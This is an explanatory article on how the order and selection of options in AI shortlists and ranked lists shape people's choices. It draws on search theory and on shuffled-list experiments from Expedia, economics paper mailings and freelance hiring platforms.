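# How AI shortlists concentrate important choices on the options listed first

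## What an AI shortlist is and how list order becomes choice

An AI shortlist is a small, ordered set of options that an AI system gives to someone making a choice. For example, a student who asks for universities that teach marine biology might get five names, and an employer who uploads three hundred applications might get ten people to interview. The system may be a chatbot built on a language model (a program that has learned to write answers from large amounts of text) or the ranking software inside a job board, property site or hiring platform. The list usually has three to ten entries, even when dozens or hundreds of options could meet the request.

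Most research on how lists shape choices predates chatbots. Economists were developing the theory of costly search in the 1970s, and computer scientists have recorded how people read web search results since the early 2000s. Much of that work also applies to AI shortlists. But a language model builds a new list for each request, so the names and their order can change when the same person asks again, as *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) points out.

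### From candidate pool to choice

Suppose a nurse is moving to a new city and wants a job with day shifts within forty minutes of her home. Sixty employers in the region meet those requirements. They are her candidate pool, whether or not she hears of them. She asks an AI assistant for suggestions and gets a ranked list of five, which is the shortlist. She reads the top three entries carefully, drops one, and adds a clinic that a friend mentioned. The three employers she now evaluates seriously are her consideration set, a term from consumer research, and she picks one of them.

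Consideration sets were small long before AI, because thinking of options and weighing them takes effort. The nurse would once have built her own set, starting from memory, friends and a few searches. Now an AI system gives her a ready-made one.

The list narrows her choice in two steps. In the selection step, the system decides which five of the sixty hospitals appear. In the ordering step, those five get unequal attention because of their places. The nurse can undo the disadvantage of fifth place by reading to the end, but an omitted hospital has no chance at all through that list, and nothing on the screen shows that it exists. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) models this by giving any option ranked below K, in a list of K places, a zero probability of examination.

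That zero applies only to choices made through the list. The nurse learned of the friend's clinic another way, so the selection step most affects people who have no other source, such as newcomers to a city or the first in a family to apply to university. Its effect is also weaker if the assistant names different employers to different people, since an option missing from one person's list may appear on another's.

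### When the options are people

The nurse is choosing among employers, but a hospital may also ask a system to pick ten applicants out of three hundred. The two steps work in the same way, except that the options are now people with their own stake in being listed, and the loss from an omission falls mainly on them instead of the chooser. When the nurse's list omits a good hospital, she bears most of the loss, because she takes a job that suits her less well. A good nurse left off the hospital's list loses an interview because of a list she cannot see, and the hospital may never notice, since any of the ten would do the job.

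Jobs, university places and dating are matching markets, in which both sides must accept each other and places are limited. Shortlists in these markets can cause congestion, which a list of films does not. If an assistant sends a thousand nurses to the same five hospitals, most of them will compete for a few posts while suitable posts elsewhere stay empty. A list can therefore look excellent to each person and still serve them badly as a group.

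*Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* (Demsyn-Jones, 2022) describes Thumbtack, a site where customers look for professionals such as plumbers, wedding planners and dog walkers. The customer picks from a ranked list, but the company counts a success only when both the customer and the professional want the job. The ranking affects both the customer's choice and the professional's income.

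### Testing user agency

Narrowing the options is not harmful in itself, since anyone who accepts a job passes over nearly all the others. A shortlist should be judged by how much user agency it leaves a person, which here means three measurable abilities: learning which options exist, reaching the ones the list omits, and choosing by one's own priorities.

To test what the nurse has learned, a researcher could show her the names of twenty local employers after she has used the assistant and count how many of the suitable ones she picks out. To test reach, the researcher could describe a suitable hospital that the list omitted and record whether she finds it and how long she takes. Guan and Cutrell (2007) ran a similar test on web search in *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank*. They placed the result people needed at different positions on the first page. When it was low on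 the page, people searched for longer and found it less often.

Researchers can test whether a list displaces people's priorities by asking a group of nurses what they care about before they see any list, then showing them the same five employers in an order that varies from nurse to nurse. If their choices follow the order more closely than the priorities they stated, the list has displaced those priorities. This is the weakest of the tests, because people often find out what they want by looking at what is available, and a change of mind may be an improvement. Satisfaction would be an even worse test, because a person can be content with the best of five employers without ever seeing a better sixth.

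### The case for short lists

Without an assistant, a nurse with sixty possible employers would probably look into only a handful, so it is fairer to compare a shortlist with that handful than with all sixty. If she knew two hospitals by name, a list of five has widened her choice. An assistant can also suggest options she didn't know how to search for, such as a hospice or an occupational health service.

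Experiments have measured some of the time and effort that AI saves. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023) reports a randomised experiment in which people answered questions comparing cars, using either an ordinary search engine or a search tool built on a language model. Those using the language model tool finished sooner and made fewer queries, averaging 1.9 against 2.5, but put more into each one. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) describes a field experiment at an online retailer in which AI rewrote shoppers' search queries. Shoppers then viewed fewer products before clicking or buying, and clicks per product viewed rose by 2.0 per cent.

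The retail study interprets this as better matching, which may well be right, but a narrower search would also lead shoppers to view fewer products. Distinguishing the two explanations requires checking what the shoppers missed, which click and sales figures cannot show.

Longer lists can also make choices worse, at least for AI agents. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulates a market in which agents shop on behalf of customers. When the number of search results rose from three to one hundred, the value that customers got fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o and by 65.4 per cent with Sonnet-4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they could see, and they tended to accept early offers. The result is evidence against the assumption that a longer list gives more choice, though people and newer models may respond differently.

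### How people read a ranked list

The position effect is the change in an option's chance of a look, or of a choice, that its place on the list causes, with the option itself unchanged. For neighbouring places it is a simple difference:

position effect = P(chosen at place k) − P(chosen at place k + 1)

Researchers have four main accounts of where it comes from.

The plainest treats attention as a property of the place. A person looks at place k with probability θₖ, and an option they look at appeals to them with probability γ, so

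P(chosen at place k) = θₖ × γ

This is the position-based model. Suppose θ is 1 for the top place, 0.6 for the second and 0.4 for the third. A plumber who moves from first to second place then keeps 60 per cent of the contacts, whoever the other plumbers are. An option's exposure is the attention it can expect at its place. *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* (Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2020) gives a standard weighting of ranks, in which place k has a weight of 1 / log₂(k + 1). The top five places then have weights of 1, 0.63, 0.50, 0.43 and 0.39. Rules for sharing out visibility often start from such weights.

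The trouble with the position-based model is that the third entry gets the same attention whether the two above it are superb or useless. The cascade model drops that assumption. A person reads from the top, stops at the first satisfactory option and never sees the rest. An option's chance of a look then depends on the failure of everything above it, in the form that *Cascading Bandits* (2015) gives:

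P(look at place k) = (1 − γ₁) × (1 − γ₂) × … × (1 − γₖ₋₁)

Suppose readers go down a list of five equally good options and choose the first that satisfies them, and each option has a 30 per cent chance of doing so. Everyone looks at the first option, 70 per cent of readers look at the second, and 24 per cent reach the last. From top to bottom, the options are chosen by 30, 21, 15, 10 and 7 per cent of readers, and 17 per cent choose none. The first option is therefore chosen about four times as often as the last because of its position alone.

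Craswell and Taylor (2008), in *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, tested models of how position affects clicks by altering the order of results on a major search engine. The cascade model best explained clicks on the early results, while a model of simple attention decay fitted poorly. However, *On Search Engine Evaluation Metrics* (2013) reports that the cascade model predicted clicks from the fourth result onward worse than a model with no position effect.

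Thumbtack's records also contradict the literal form of the cascade model. Some customers contact several professionals, and some stop scrolling without contacting anyone. Demsyn-Jones found that among customers who contacted exactly two people from a list, about 30 per cent approached the lower-ranked one first. People hiring a builder compare options and return to earlier ones. People choosing a hospital or a university presumably do so even more, so the pure cascade is a poor guide to large decisions, though it may describe how someone skims a list before comparing the options seriously.

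Neither formula explains how good an option has to be before a person stops looking. The economist Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, answered that for an ideal searcher. Picture a row of closed boxes. Each holds a prize x of unknown size, the searcher knows the odds for each box, and opening one costs a fee c. She may keep only the best prize she has found. Weitzman showed that each box has a reservation price z, which depends on that box alone. Leaving out the cost of waiting, it is the number that solves

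c = expected value of max(x − z, 0)

A box's z is the fallback value that would leave her indifferent between opening the box and walking away. The best policy is to open the closed box with the highest z next, and to stop once the best prize she has found beats the z of every closed box. In the job-search version, the prize is the value of future wages, the fee includes the strain of looking, and the fallback is the current job.

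The rule means that a well-informed searcher would not always follow the order of a list that puts the best average fit on top. One of Weitzman's examples compares a safe research project, which saves either 55 or 100 with equal odds, with a gamble that saves 240 one time in five and otherwise nothing. Taken alone, the safe project is worth far more, 55.5 against 19.7 after costs and interest. Yet it is best to try the gamble first, because success there ends the search.

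Researchers derive position effects from this theory by assuming that a person sees the whole list but needs more effort to investigate lower entries. Suppose a job would be worth 100 to the nurse with probability one half and nothing otherwise. The formula reduces to z = 100 − c/0.5. If looking into the job takes effort equivalent to 5, z is 90; if a low place on the list raises that effort to 20, z falls to 60. If she already has an offer worth 70, she looks into the job only when it is high on the list.

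Weitzman acknowledged that many of the assumptions are unrealistic. The searcher opens one box at a time, learns nothing about one box from another, and never loses a prize she has found, whereas job seekers apply to several employers at once and offers expire. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, removes another assumption by letting the searcher take a box unopened, as someone does when they accept an assistant's top suggestion without checking it. This saves the fee but risks disappointing contents, and it can change both the order of search and when to stop.

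The remaining explanation starts from the fact that people cannot investigate options they don't know exist. *Optimal Search and Discovery* (Greminger, 2019) models a consumer who has an awareness set, the options she knows a little about, and a consideration set, the options she has examined fully. At each moment she can choose an option she has examined, inspect one she is aware of, or make the effort to discover more, for instance by scrolling down. Each action has a reservation value, and she takes the action with the highest one. Options low on the list lose out because she stops before she reaches them.

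*Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives* (Greminger, 2021) proves that options people are more likely to choose once they find them gain at least as much from moving up a list as less attractive options do. Hotel data from the travel site Expedia show the same pattern. The earlier paper also finds that once the pool of options is large enough, making new options easier to discover helps a consumer more than making known ones easier to inspect.

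The model fits an AI shortlist fairly well if "discovering" means asking for five more names. Asking takes a few seconds, but the nurse will not bother if she expects the next five to be worse than the ones she has. Her expectation depends on how strongly she believes the assistant listed the best ones first.

### Trust in the ranker

Trust in the order can also change how people judge an option they have already read. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, tracked the eyes of Cornell students as they used Google. The students looked at the top two results almost equally often but clicked the top one far more. The top result might simply have been better, so the researchers asked judges who didn't know the order to compare the results.

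When the judges preferred the top result to the second, students who clicked only one of the two chose the top one 19 times out of 20. When the judges preferred the second result, these students chose it only 2 times out of 7, although they should have favored it just as strongly if they were going by content alone. For another group, the researchers secretly swapped the top two results. When the judges preferred the result now in second place, 10 single clicks still went to the top result and 7 went to the one the judges preferred.

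Trust needs its own term in the formula. Vardasbi and colleagues use a model in which γ is the chance that an option really suits the person, sₖ is the chance that a suitable option looks suitable at place k, and uₖ is the chance that an unsuitable one does:

P(chosen at place k) = θₖ × [sₖ × γ + uₖ × (1 − γ)]

Suppose the nurse reads the top two entries carefully, so θ is 1 for each, and always recognises a suitable employer. The first employer has a 40 per cent chance of suiting her and the second 60 per cent. Suppose also that an unsuitable employer looks acceptable to her half the time in first place, but only one time in ten in second place. The formula then gives 70 per cent for the first employer and 64 per cent for the second, so she leans towards the worse option even though she has read both entries.

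It is not settled how strong this effect is. *In Google we trust*, by Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, reported that Cornell students strongly favoured higher links even when the descriptions were less relevant. *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, by Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski, repeated the experiment in Germany in 2016 and found that what people looked at still depended on position, but what they clicked depended on relevance. Both samples were small. The German study had 25 students, and the part of the Cornell study that changed the order of the links had 16 with usable eye recordings.

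*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) reports a product-choice test in which order moved people's choices by only 4 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. GPT-4.1 Nano, one of the AI models in the same test, favoured the first product by 90 points.

It is often reasonable for a busy person to trust a list's order, since first place is evidence of quality if the ranker is usually right. That trust becomes risky when people extend it to a system that has not been shown to be reliable for the question at hand. Trust probably explains more of the position effect on an AI shortlist than on a search page, because five entries fit on one screen and most people can read them all.

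### Separating place from quality

Click records alone don't show how much an option's position affects choice. Ranking systems are designed to put better options higher, so the top option gets more clicks partly because of its position and partly because it is better. Comparing raw click counts overstates the effect of position by attributing the whole difference to it.

Listing better options first can make position seem to matter more than it does. Suppose a list shows two plumbers. Of the customers who look at each plumber, 30 per cent contact the better one and 20 per cent contact the other. Everyone looks at first place and 60 per cent look at second. If the better plumber is always on top, the contact rates are 30 per cent and 12 per cent, which suggests that second place is worth 40 per cent of first, when the true figure is 60 per cent. If a coin toss decides the order, each plumber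 is on top half the time, the rates become 25 per cent and 15 per cent, and their ratio is the correct 0.6. Random order works because it breaks the link between place and quality, including aspects of quality that nobody recorded, whereas statistical adjustment without it can remove only the aspects someone measured.

Thumbtack tested the effect of list order on live traffic. The company feared that fully random lists would put customers off, so on half its searches it picked one of eleven pairs of positions, mostly adjacent, and swapped the two professionals listed there if the list was long enough. For each position, it then averaged the contact rates of the professionals usually listed there and those swapped in. The share of visitors who contacted anyone fell by 0.47 per cent, a drop that could have been due to chance. Position affected contact rates considerably, most of all near the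 top, but Demsyn-Jones found the effect much smaller than the company had earlier estimated from unshuffled data.

A ranker that learns from raw contact rates can reinforce its own order, because whoever starts at the top gets more contacts, looks better as a result and stays there. Thumbtack had corrected for this with its inflated estimates, which gave too much credit to professionals low on the list. After it switched to the estimates from random swaps, the share of visitors making contact rose by 1.6 per cent, though the new ranking model also included other changes.

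Shuffling a list to measure the effect of position also has a limit, because the new order can change how people read. When Joachims and colleagues reversed Google's results, students looked at more of them, and the average rank of the result they clicked went from 2.66 to 4.03. In the German experiment, people spent 37.6 seconds on a reversed page and 16.5 on a normal one. A test with a badly scrambled list therefore measures how people read a list they have begun to doubt. Swapping adjacent results disturbs readers less, but it reveals little about what would happen if the tenth option were listed first.

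### The effective number of options

A position effect concerns a single option. To describe how far choice has concentrated across a whole group of people, one can count the effective number of options:

effective number = 1 / (sum of the squared choice shares)

If a thousand nurses spread themselves evenly over five employers, each share is 0.2, the squares of the shares add up to 0.2, and the effective number is 5. If the shares are instead 40, 25, 15, 12 and 8 per cent from the top of the list down, the squares are 0.16, 0.0625, 0.0225, 0.0144 and 0.0064. They add up to 0.2658, and one divided by that is about 3.8, so choices are as concentrated as if the nurses had spread themselves evenly over slightly fewer than four employers. In the cascade example, the effective number for the five identical options is about 4.0, counting only the readers who chose something, and that concentration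 comes entirely from the order of the list.

Measured in the same units, the selection step can have a much larger effect. If every nurse gets the same five names out of sixty and uses no other source, the effective number cannot exceed five, however evenly they read. The starting figure for comparison is less than sixty and has to be estimated, because without the assistant the nurses would have concentrated on hospitals they had heard of. If the assistant gives different nurses different lists, the effective number for the whole group can rise well above five, even though each nurse sees at most five names.

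A low effective number does not mean that anyone chose badly. If 90 per cent of the nurses pick the one hospital that guarantees day shifts because they want day shifts, the effective number drops to about 1.2, but none of them has lost anything.

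## Experiments that shuffled search results

To measure the effect of order on its own, researchers need shuffled lists. The early experiments were small. The Cornell team that swapped Google's top two results tracked students' eyes, but based its conclusion about trust on a few dozen clicks. The two larger experiments below recorded only what people opened, booked or downloaded, but they followed thousands of people who were making their own choices rather than doing assigned tasks.

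### The Expedia data

In 2013 the travel site Expedia released records of hotel searches as part of a competition to improve its ranking software. Ursu (2016), in *The Power of Rankings*, a doctoral dissertation in economics, used these records to measure how a hotel's position in the list affects whether people choose it. The cleaned data cover about 166,000 searches between November 2012 and June 2013. For about 30 per cent of them, Expedia listed the hotels in random order. Ursu later confirmed that the share of random lists stayed constant through the day, and that hotels at the top of those lists were no better than hotels at the bottom.

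The 51,510 shuffled searches showed about 26 hotels each, at an average price of $172 a night. People opened 1.14 hotel pages per search, and 8 per cent of searches ended in a booking.

Those figures are too high for ordinary visitors, because Expedia left out every search in which the person opened nothing, and it did not say how many searches it left out. Ursu had fuller records from a similar travel site, covering searches for Manhattan hotels in October 2009. Only 23 per cent of those searches led to any click, and the average was 0.42 clicks per search.

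Leaving out searches without clicks raises the click rate at every place by the same factor, so the ratios between places stay the same. Suppose one search in four leads to a click, and the true click rates are 2 per cent in first place and 1 per cent in tenth. The omission raises these to 8 and 4 per cent. The first rate is still twice the second, but the gap between them has grown from 1 percentage point to 4. The results also describe only people who were interested enough to open something.

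Expedia also included extra searches that ended in a booking, and did so unevenly. About 92 per cent of the searches with its own ranking ended in a booking, against 8 per cent of the shuffled ones, so comparing the raw booking rates doesn't measure how much better Expedia's ranking was than a random order.

### Position changes what people open

In the shuffled lists, hotels in the top five places had a click rate 6.2 percentage points higher than hotels below twentieth place, after Ursu controlled for price, star rating and other features. The advantage was 2.7 points for places six to ten and 0.8 points for places sixteen to twenty.

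By a rough calculation from these figures, if only order affected clicks, the top four hotels in a list of 26 would get about 31 per cent of them, twice their equal share (an advertisement took the fifth place). The effective number of options would still be about 21, so attention would be fairly widely spread in a list of hotels this long.

Once people had opened a hotel's page, its place on the shuffled list made no measurable difference to whether they booked it. About 7 per cent of clicks ended in a booking, and that share was almost identical for the top five places and for those below twentieth, with a margin of error of about half a percentage point. In Expedia's own ranking, hotels near the top got more clicks and more bookings per click, as one would expect if the better hotels were ranked higher.

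Greminger reanalysed the same data in a paper last revised in March 2026. He found that moving a hotel from the middle of a shuffled list to the top raised its click rate by about 40 per cent of the average click rate, and its booking rate by about 38 per cent of the average booking rate. These similar increases are consistent with position affecting only which hotels people open.

First place may be an exception. The odds of a click were about 30 per cent higher there than in second place, but the odds of a booking were the same. The shuffled searches produced only 3,930 bookings, so this could be due to chance. It could also mean that some people open the first entry out of habit and find nothing that makes them want to book it.

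For the nurse with five employers on her list, researching an employer is the equivalent of opening a hotel's page. If she behaves like the hotel customers, the order affects which employers she researches, and she then judges each one by what she finds. But an AI assistant often gives a confidently worded summary with each name, and she may choose from the summaries alone. The hotel data cannot show how order would affect that choice, because customers had to open a hotel's page to book it.

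### What one place is worth

Ursu put a price on position by using Weitzman's model of costly search. The cost of opening the hotel at place k is

cost = exp(a + b × k)

where a sets the general level and b sets how quickly the cost rises down the list. The published article, also called *The Power of Rankings* (2018), reports an average position effect of $1.92. In other words, moving a hotel down one place discourages people from opening it about as much as adding $1.92 to its price.

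The dissertation had put the average at $2.64, with estimates for four destinations ranging from $0.84 to $5.09, so the figure depends a good deal on the place and the version of the model. It is still lower than most estimates from unshuffled lists, some of which reached $35. In those studies, some of the measured effect of position was probably due to the appeal of better hotels.

The model's estimate of the cost of opening a page at all is much less believable, exceeding $127 in the dissertation. Ursu attributes this to the data, in which nearly everyone clicks once and repeat searches by the same person look like searches by different people. On the Manhattan site, linking each person's searches cut the estimate from $71 to $30. The estimated cost of a lower position is more reliable, because it depends on where people click and hardly at all on how often they click.

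### Effort or expectation

People may skip the lower entries because reaching them takes effort, or because they expect them to be worse. Ursu separated these explanations using Expedia's advertisements for unnamed discount hotels. When an advertisement took fifth place, the fifth hotel moved down to sixth. It was still the fifth hotel in Expedia's order, so people had no new reason to expect it to be worse, yet its click rate fell by about 2 percentage points. Ursu concludes that position affects clicks because reaching lower entries takes effort.

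The test is clever but provides limited evidence, because almost 99 per cent of searches included such advertisements. The comparison group was therefore small, and the people in it were planning shorter trips at shorter notice. Some people may also have clicked the advertisement itself, but the data do not record those clicks.

Another difficulty with Ursu's model is that clicks far down the shuffled lists did not lead to bookings more often than clicks near the top. The model assumes that travellers see the whole list and that lower entries take more effort to open. Such a traveller would open the twentieth hotel only if it looked unusually promising, so clicks far down the list should lead to bookings more often.

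Greminger's discovery model avoids the problem because it assumes that someone who stops scrolling at the eighth hotel never sees the ninth, however good it is. The model reproduces the decline in bookings down the list. A Weitzman model understates that decline but fits the clicks better.

He estimates that the average person would pay only 2 cents to reveal one more hotel. Even this small cost can stop people from looking further because they probably won't want the next hotel. The 2 cents measures the effort of seeing another entry, whereas Ursu's $1.92 is the price change that would offset a lower position.

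Greminger does not claim to have settled whether people stop scrolling because it takes effort or because they expect little from the next hotel. Both would produce the same behaviour, so they can't be told apart without data on what people believed about the list. His 2-cent estimate of the cost of scrolling therefore depends on his assumptions about those beliefs. If effort does explain the position effect, the effect should nearly disappear on an AI shortlist of five names.

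### Which hotels gain most

Moving up the list helped cheap hotels more than expensive ones. With other features held at their average, the gain in clicks from moving up one place fell from 0.19 percentage points for the cheapest tenth of hotels to below 0.07 for the most expensive tenth. The gain in bookings fell by about 80 per cent. The typical gain in clicks ranged from 0.05 points for hotels with the least general appeal to over 0.2 for those with the most.

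This is partly arithmetic. If a lower place cuts every hotel's audience by the same proportion, the hotel that most viewers would choose loses the most customers. But a bad order still does the most damage when it puts a good option low on the list.

### Orders built for welfare, bookings or revenue

Greminger then used his model to simulate different ways of ordering the same hotels. One order ranks each hotel by how much a traveller could expect to gain from discovering it. He designed it to raise consumer welfare, meaning the value of the traveller's choice minus the effort of searching, and found that it also came close to maximising bookings. He designed the other order to raise revenue. To build it, he tried each hotel in last place, kept the one that left total revenue highest, and repeated this for each position up the list.

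The table gives Greminger's results as changes from a random order, assuming that travellers learn how the new list works.

| Outcome | Expedia's own order | Order for welfare and bookings | Order for revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookings | +1.8% | +12.1% | +9.8% |
| Revenue | +1.4% | +5.9% | +10.5% |
| Average price of a booking | −0.4% | −5.5% | +0.7% |
| Welfare, average per traveller | +$0.02 | +$0.11 | +$0.08 |
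| Welfare, per traveller who books | +$2.15 | +$12.20 | +$9.30 |

Ordering hotels for revenue gives travellers about three quarters of the benefit of ordering them for travellers' welfare. A site that earns a commission makes nothing from an expensive hotel that nobody books, so it has a reason to put appealing hotels first. If travellers don't notice the change, the revenue order still gives them most of the benefit, but the gains per booking are smaller, at $8.15 for the welfare order and $5.65 for the revenue order.

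Ursu's simulations showed more conflict between matching travellers' preferences and raising revenue. Greminger reports that, in the published version, ranking hotels by their appeal to travellers reduced revenue in three of four destinations. He attributes the difference to the Weitzman model, which underestimates how many bookings a good ranking adds.

His result is reassuring about commissions, but it covers only a simulated site that has information on travellers' preferences, earns a fixed percentage of the price and does not sell places on the list. An assistant that took payment for recommending particular employers or universities would have different incentives.

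The two models also differ on what people lose when the order is bad. In Ursu's dissertation, more than 40 per cent of the benefit of a better order came from saved effort. In Greminger's simulation, less scrolling accounts for 17 cents of the $12.20, and nearly all the rest comes from finding a better hotel. Greminger's result is more convincing because his model fits the bookings better. It is also more worrying for user agency, because people can tell when they have wasted effort but not when they have missed a better hotel.

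### Economists and their reading lists

The other large experiment studied economists who subscribed to New Economics Papers, a free service that emails lists of recent research in their field. Its editors usually try to put the more interesting papers near the top. Novarese and Wilson shuffled about a third of the lists in 29 fields during late 2008 and early 2009, without telling the subscribers (*Being in the Right Place*, 2013).

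*Being in the Right Place* (Harris, Novarese and Wilson, 2018), a later version of the study, analysed 530 lists with 6,624 entries and 35,004 downloads from 9,364 computers. In the editors' order, the paper listed first got 57 per cent more downloads than the average paper. In the shuffled lists, whichever paper came first still got 42 per cent more. So about a quarter of the first paper's advantage in the editors' order came from the editors' judgement, and the rest came from being first.

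The shuffled lists also help to explain why being first matters. The last paper in a shuffled list got 23 per cent more downloads than average, and clearly more than the paper just above it. If readers were only trusting the editor's order or growing tired as they read, downloads should have fallen steadily from top to bottom.

Harris and colleagues estimated the pattern for each reader and found that 72 per cent favoured both ends of the list. Only 1 or 2 per cent showed a steady rise or fall, so bottom-up reading is unlikely to explain why papers at the end did well. Download times showed that when readers took several papers from one list, they worked straight down the page in 67 per cent of cases and jumped back and forth in 27 to 30 per cent. The researchers think both ends of a list stand out, perhaps because many people read to the end and then go back up.

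This evidence rules out trust and fatigue as complete explanations, but either could still contribute. A reader might trust the editor about the first paper and notice the last one because nothing comes after it. Readers were also somewhat more likely to download papers from the shuffled lists, possibly because they sensed that something was wrong and read more carefully.

In the 2013 analysis, shuffling removed the advantage of first place in shorter lists but not in longer ones. The average list had about twelve papers. An AI shortlist is usually shorter than that, so its order may have less influence than the headline figure of 42 per cent implies.

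AI agents that shop for people also seem to favour both ends of a list. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared 7,000 shopping sessions by five language models with field data on people. The agents inspected more listings than people did and were less discouraged by a low position, but they were least likely to inspect listings in the middle. This dip shrank when the models used more reasoning effort. Wadi and Ma describe the dip as a difference from human shoppers, though the economists' downloads show a similar preference for both ends.

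### From hotel rooms to life decisions

All these experiments compare positions on a list, so they don't measure what happens to a hotel or a paper that the list leaves out.

These experiments also concern small choices, such as which hotel to book for a few nights or which economics paper to download. Reading one more line takes the same effort whether it lists a hotel or an employer, but finding a better employer is worth far more. If effort is the main reason people favor the options listed first, position should matter much less when the nurse chooses a job.

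People who search harder may depend less on order. Ursu ran the model again on searches with at least two clicks and found no clear disadvantage to a lower position in any of the four destinations, but the sample had only a couple of hundred searches. Harris and colleagues describe a similar experiment, by Feenberg and others, with email lists from the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation. Position effects in that experiment weakened in summer, when readers were less busy.

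Other features of large decisions could make order matter more. Researching an employer thoroughly may take the nurse a day of calls and visits, so she will do it for only a few, and her choice of which few may depend on the list's order. She also has less chance to learn from mistakes than someone who books hotels every month and can find out whether a site's top suggestion is usually good. A school leaver who picks a university once can't learn this way, and may rely on the order because they have nothing better to go on.

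The experiments show that position alone changes what people examine, even among experts reading about their own field. They are weaker evidence of how large the effect is in other settings. The figures of $1.92 and 42 per cent may not apply to the nurse, who has a list of five employers and may think about the choice for weeks.

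## Field experiments on hiring and matching platforms

Employers hiring a worker have more at stake than travellers booking a hotel, so list order might matter less to them. Researchers have tested this on online labour markets, where employers hire freelancers for remote work such as programming, design and translation. These sites record who applied, who was interviewed, who was hired and how the employer rated the work.

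### Paying for the top three places

For five weeks in September and October 2021, one of these markets let freelancers bid for the top three places in an employer's list of applicants. *Sponsored Advertising in Labor Markets* (Filippas, Horton and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 106,788 employers, 510,975 freelancers and about 3.7 million applications. Freelancers bid in a sealed auction, using the 15-cent "coins" they also spend on applying. The site's algorithm ordered the rest of the list. Before the experiment, the average job drew about twenty applications.

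Comparing freelancers who paid with those who didn't would mix three influences. People may pay for the jobs that suit them best, a high place gets them noticed, and a label showing that they paid may impress or put off the employer. To separate these influences, the site randomly gave each employer one of four versions of the list. Freelancers did not know which version an employer had.

The table shows how much each version raised a sponsored application's chances, compared with sponsored applications on the unchanged list.

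| Version of the list | Employers | Sponsored applications on top | "Highly Interested" label | Site's own "Best Match" label | Rise in chance of an interview | Rise in chance of a hire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sponsorship | 37,616 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 28.7% | 40.8% |
| No sponsorship label | 15,917 | Yes | No | Yes | 20.3% | 32.5% |
| No "Best Match" label | 15,838 | Yes | Yes | No | 27.8% | 41.5% |
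| Unchanged list | 37,417 | No | No | Yes | – | – |

On the unchanged list, a bid had no effect on what the employer saw, and the site refunded the coins. Sponsored applications there still led to a hire 3.0 per cent of the time, against 1.5 per cent for the others, and this difference comes from self-selection. About two thirds of the gap remained between applications by the same freelancer, so freelancers seem to bid on jobs they suit, or to put more work into the applications they sponsor.

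The version without a sponsorship label isolates the effect of position, because employers could not see that anyone had paid. Top placement alone raised the chance of a hire by 32.5 per cent, or about one percentage point. Adding the label brought the increase to 40.8 per cent, so the label accounted for about a fifth of it. Removing the site's "Best Match" label made no measurable difference.

Employers who hovered over the "Highly Interested" label learned that the freelancer had paid. They seem to have taken the label as a good sign, since it helped freelancers most in the kinds of work where those who paid were the strongest candidates. Disclosure therefore increased the advantage of paid placement in this experiment. But the label's wording was flattering, and a label that read "Paid" might have had a different effect.

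### Who gained and who lost

In the study's simple averages, top placement without a label raised the hiring rate for sponsored applications from 3.0 to about 3.7 per cent. This gain of roughly 23 per cent is closer to the true position effect than the figure of 32.5 per cent, which overstates the gain because it measures how much the gap between sponsored and other applications widened. The gap widened partly because the hiring rate for other applications fell from 1.5 to 1.3 per cent.

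Employers made no more hires in total, spent about the same amount, took about as long to hire and gave similar ratings to the people they hired. Employers had no measurable loss, but some freelancers got work that would otherwise have gone to others.

The experiment doesn't show what happens when someone moves from the bottom of a list to the top. Freelancers who paid were better candidates than average, so the site's algorithm would probably have ranked many of them fairly high anyway. The jobs were also small: employers spent an average of $257 per posting, including postings that ended without a hire. An employer filling a permanent post may read more of the list.

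### Order mainly decides who gets examined

Sponsorship helped applicants by getting them more interviews. Among applicants who were interviewed, it made no detectable difference to who got the job, with a margin of error of about one percentage point. List order mainly affected which applicants employers examined, as it did with the hotels on Expedia's shuffled lists.

This result also suggests that employers had been missing good candidates. Top placement led them to interview more people, but the share of interviews that ended in a hire did not fall, so the additional people were probably about as employable as the rest.

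Lu's (2018) doctoral dissertation, *Search and Signaling on an Online Labor Market*, includes a study of "recommended" badges written with Moshe Barach and Ming Leung. It found a similar pattern among applicants who had almost the same place in the list. An algorithm on a freelancing site gave every applicant a hidden score between 0 and 1, sorted the list by score, and put a badge on everyone who scored at least 0.5. Applicants who score 0.499 and 0.501 are almost equally qualified and appear close together, so a sudden jump in outcomes at 0.5 should come from the badge.

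This method, called regression discontinuity, measures the badge's effect only for people near the cut-off, and it is not a randomised trial. The data cover 1,574,204 applications to 136,548 jobs in the spring of 2016. At the cut-off, the chance that an employer opened an application rose from 26.7 to 35.9 per cent, and the chance of a hire rose from 2.1 to 3.1 per cent.

Lu and his co-authors traced the gain through the steps of hiring:

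P(hired) = P(viewed) × P(interviewed, if viewed) × P(hired, if interviewed)

The badge raised the first probability by about 35 per cent. It raised the second from 27.5 to 28.8 per cent and had no detectable effect on the third. The researchers attribute 72 per cent of the overall gain to more employers opening the application. The equation leaves out the roughly 30 per cent of hires that employers made without an interview.

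The badge had a much larger effect than the sponsorship label, perhaps because it could draw attention to someone in the middle of the list, whereas sponsored applicants were already at the top.

Its effect on hiring was also nearly five times as large for low-value jobs as for high-value ones. This is evidence that people depend less on a system's suggestions when more is at stake. But the jobs were all freelance contracts, and the typical one took about ten hours and cost $75, so the comparison provides little evidence about permanent jobs.

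### When extra attention doesn't lead to hires

More attention does not always lead to more hires. *How Do Intermediaries Shape Labor Market Efficiency?* (Haanwinckel, Sahni and Waisman, 2025) describes a 2019 experiment with 464,986 employers on another freelancing site. For a random half of them, the site moved freelancers with paid memberships to the top of the search results and labeled them as advertisements.

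The share of employers who opened a paying member's profile rose from 24.8 to 26.4 per cent, and employers invited more paying members to apply. But they did not hire more paying members, and they hired fewer freelancers without memberships. The share of employers who hired anyone fell from 29.3 to 29.0 per cent, a relative drop of 0.9 per cent that was barely statistically significant.

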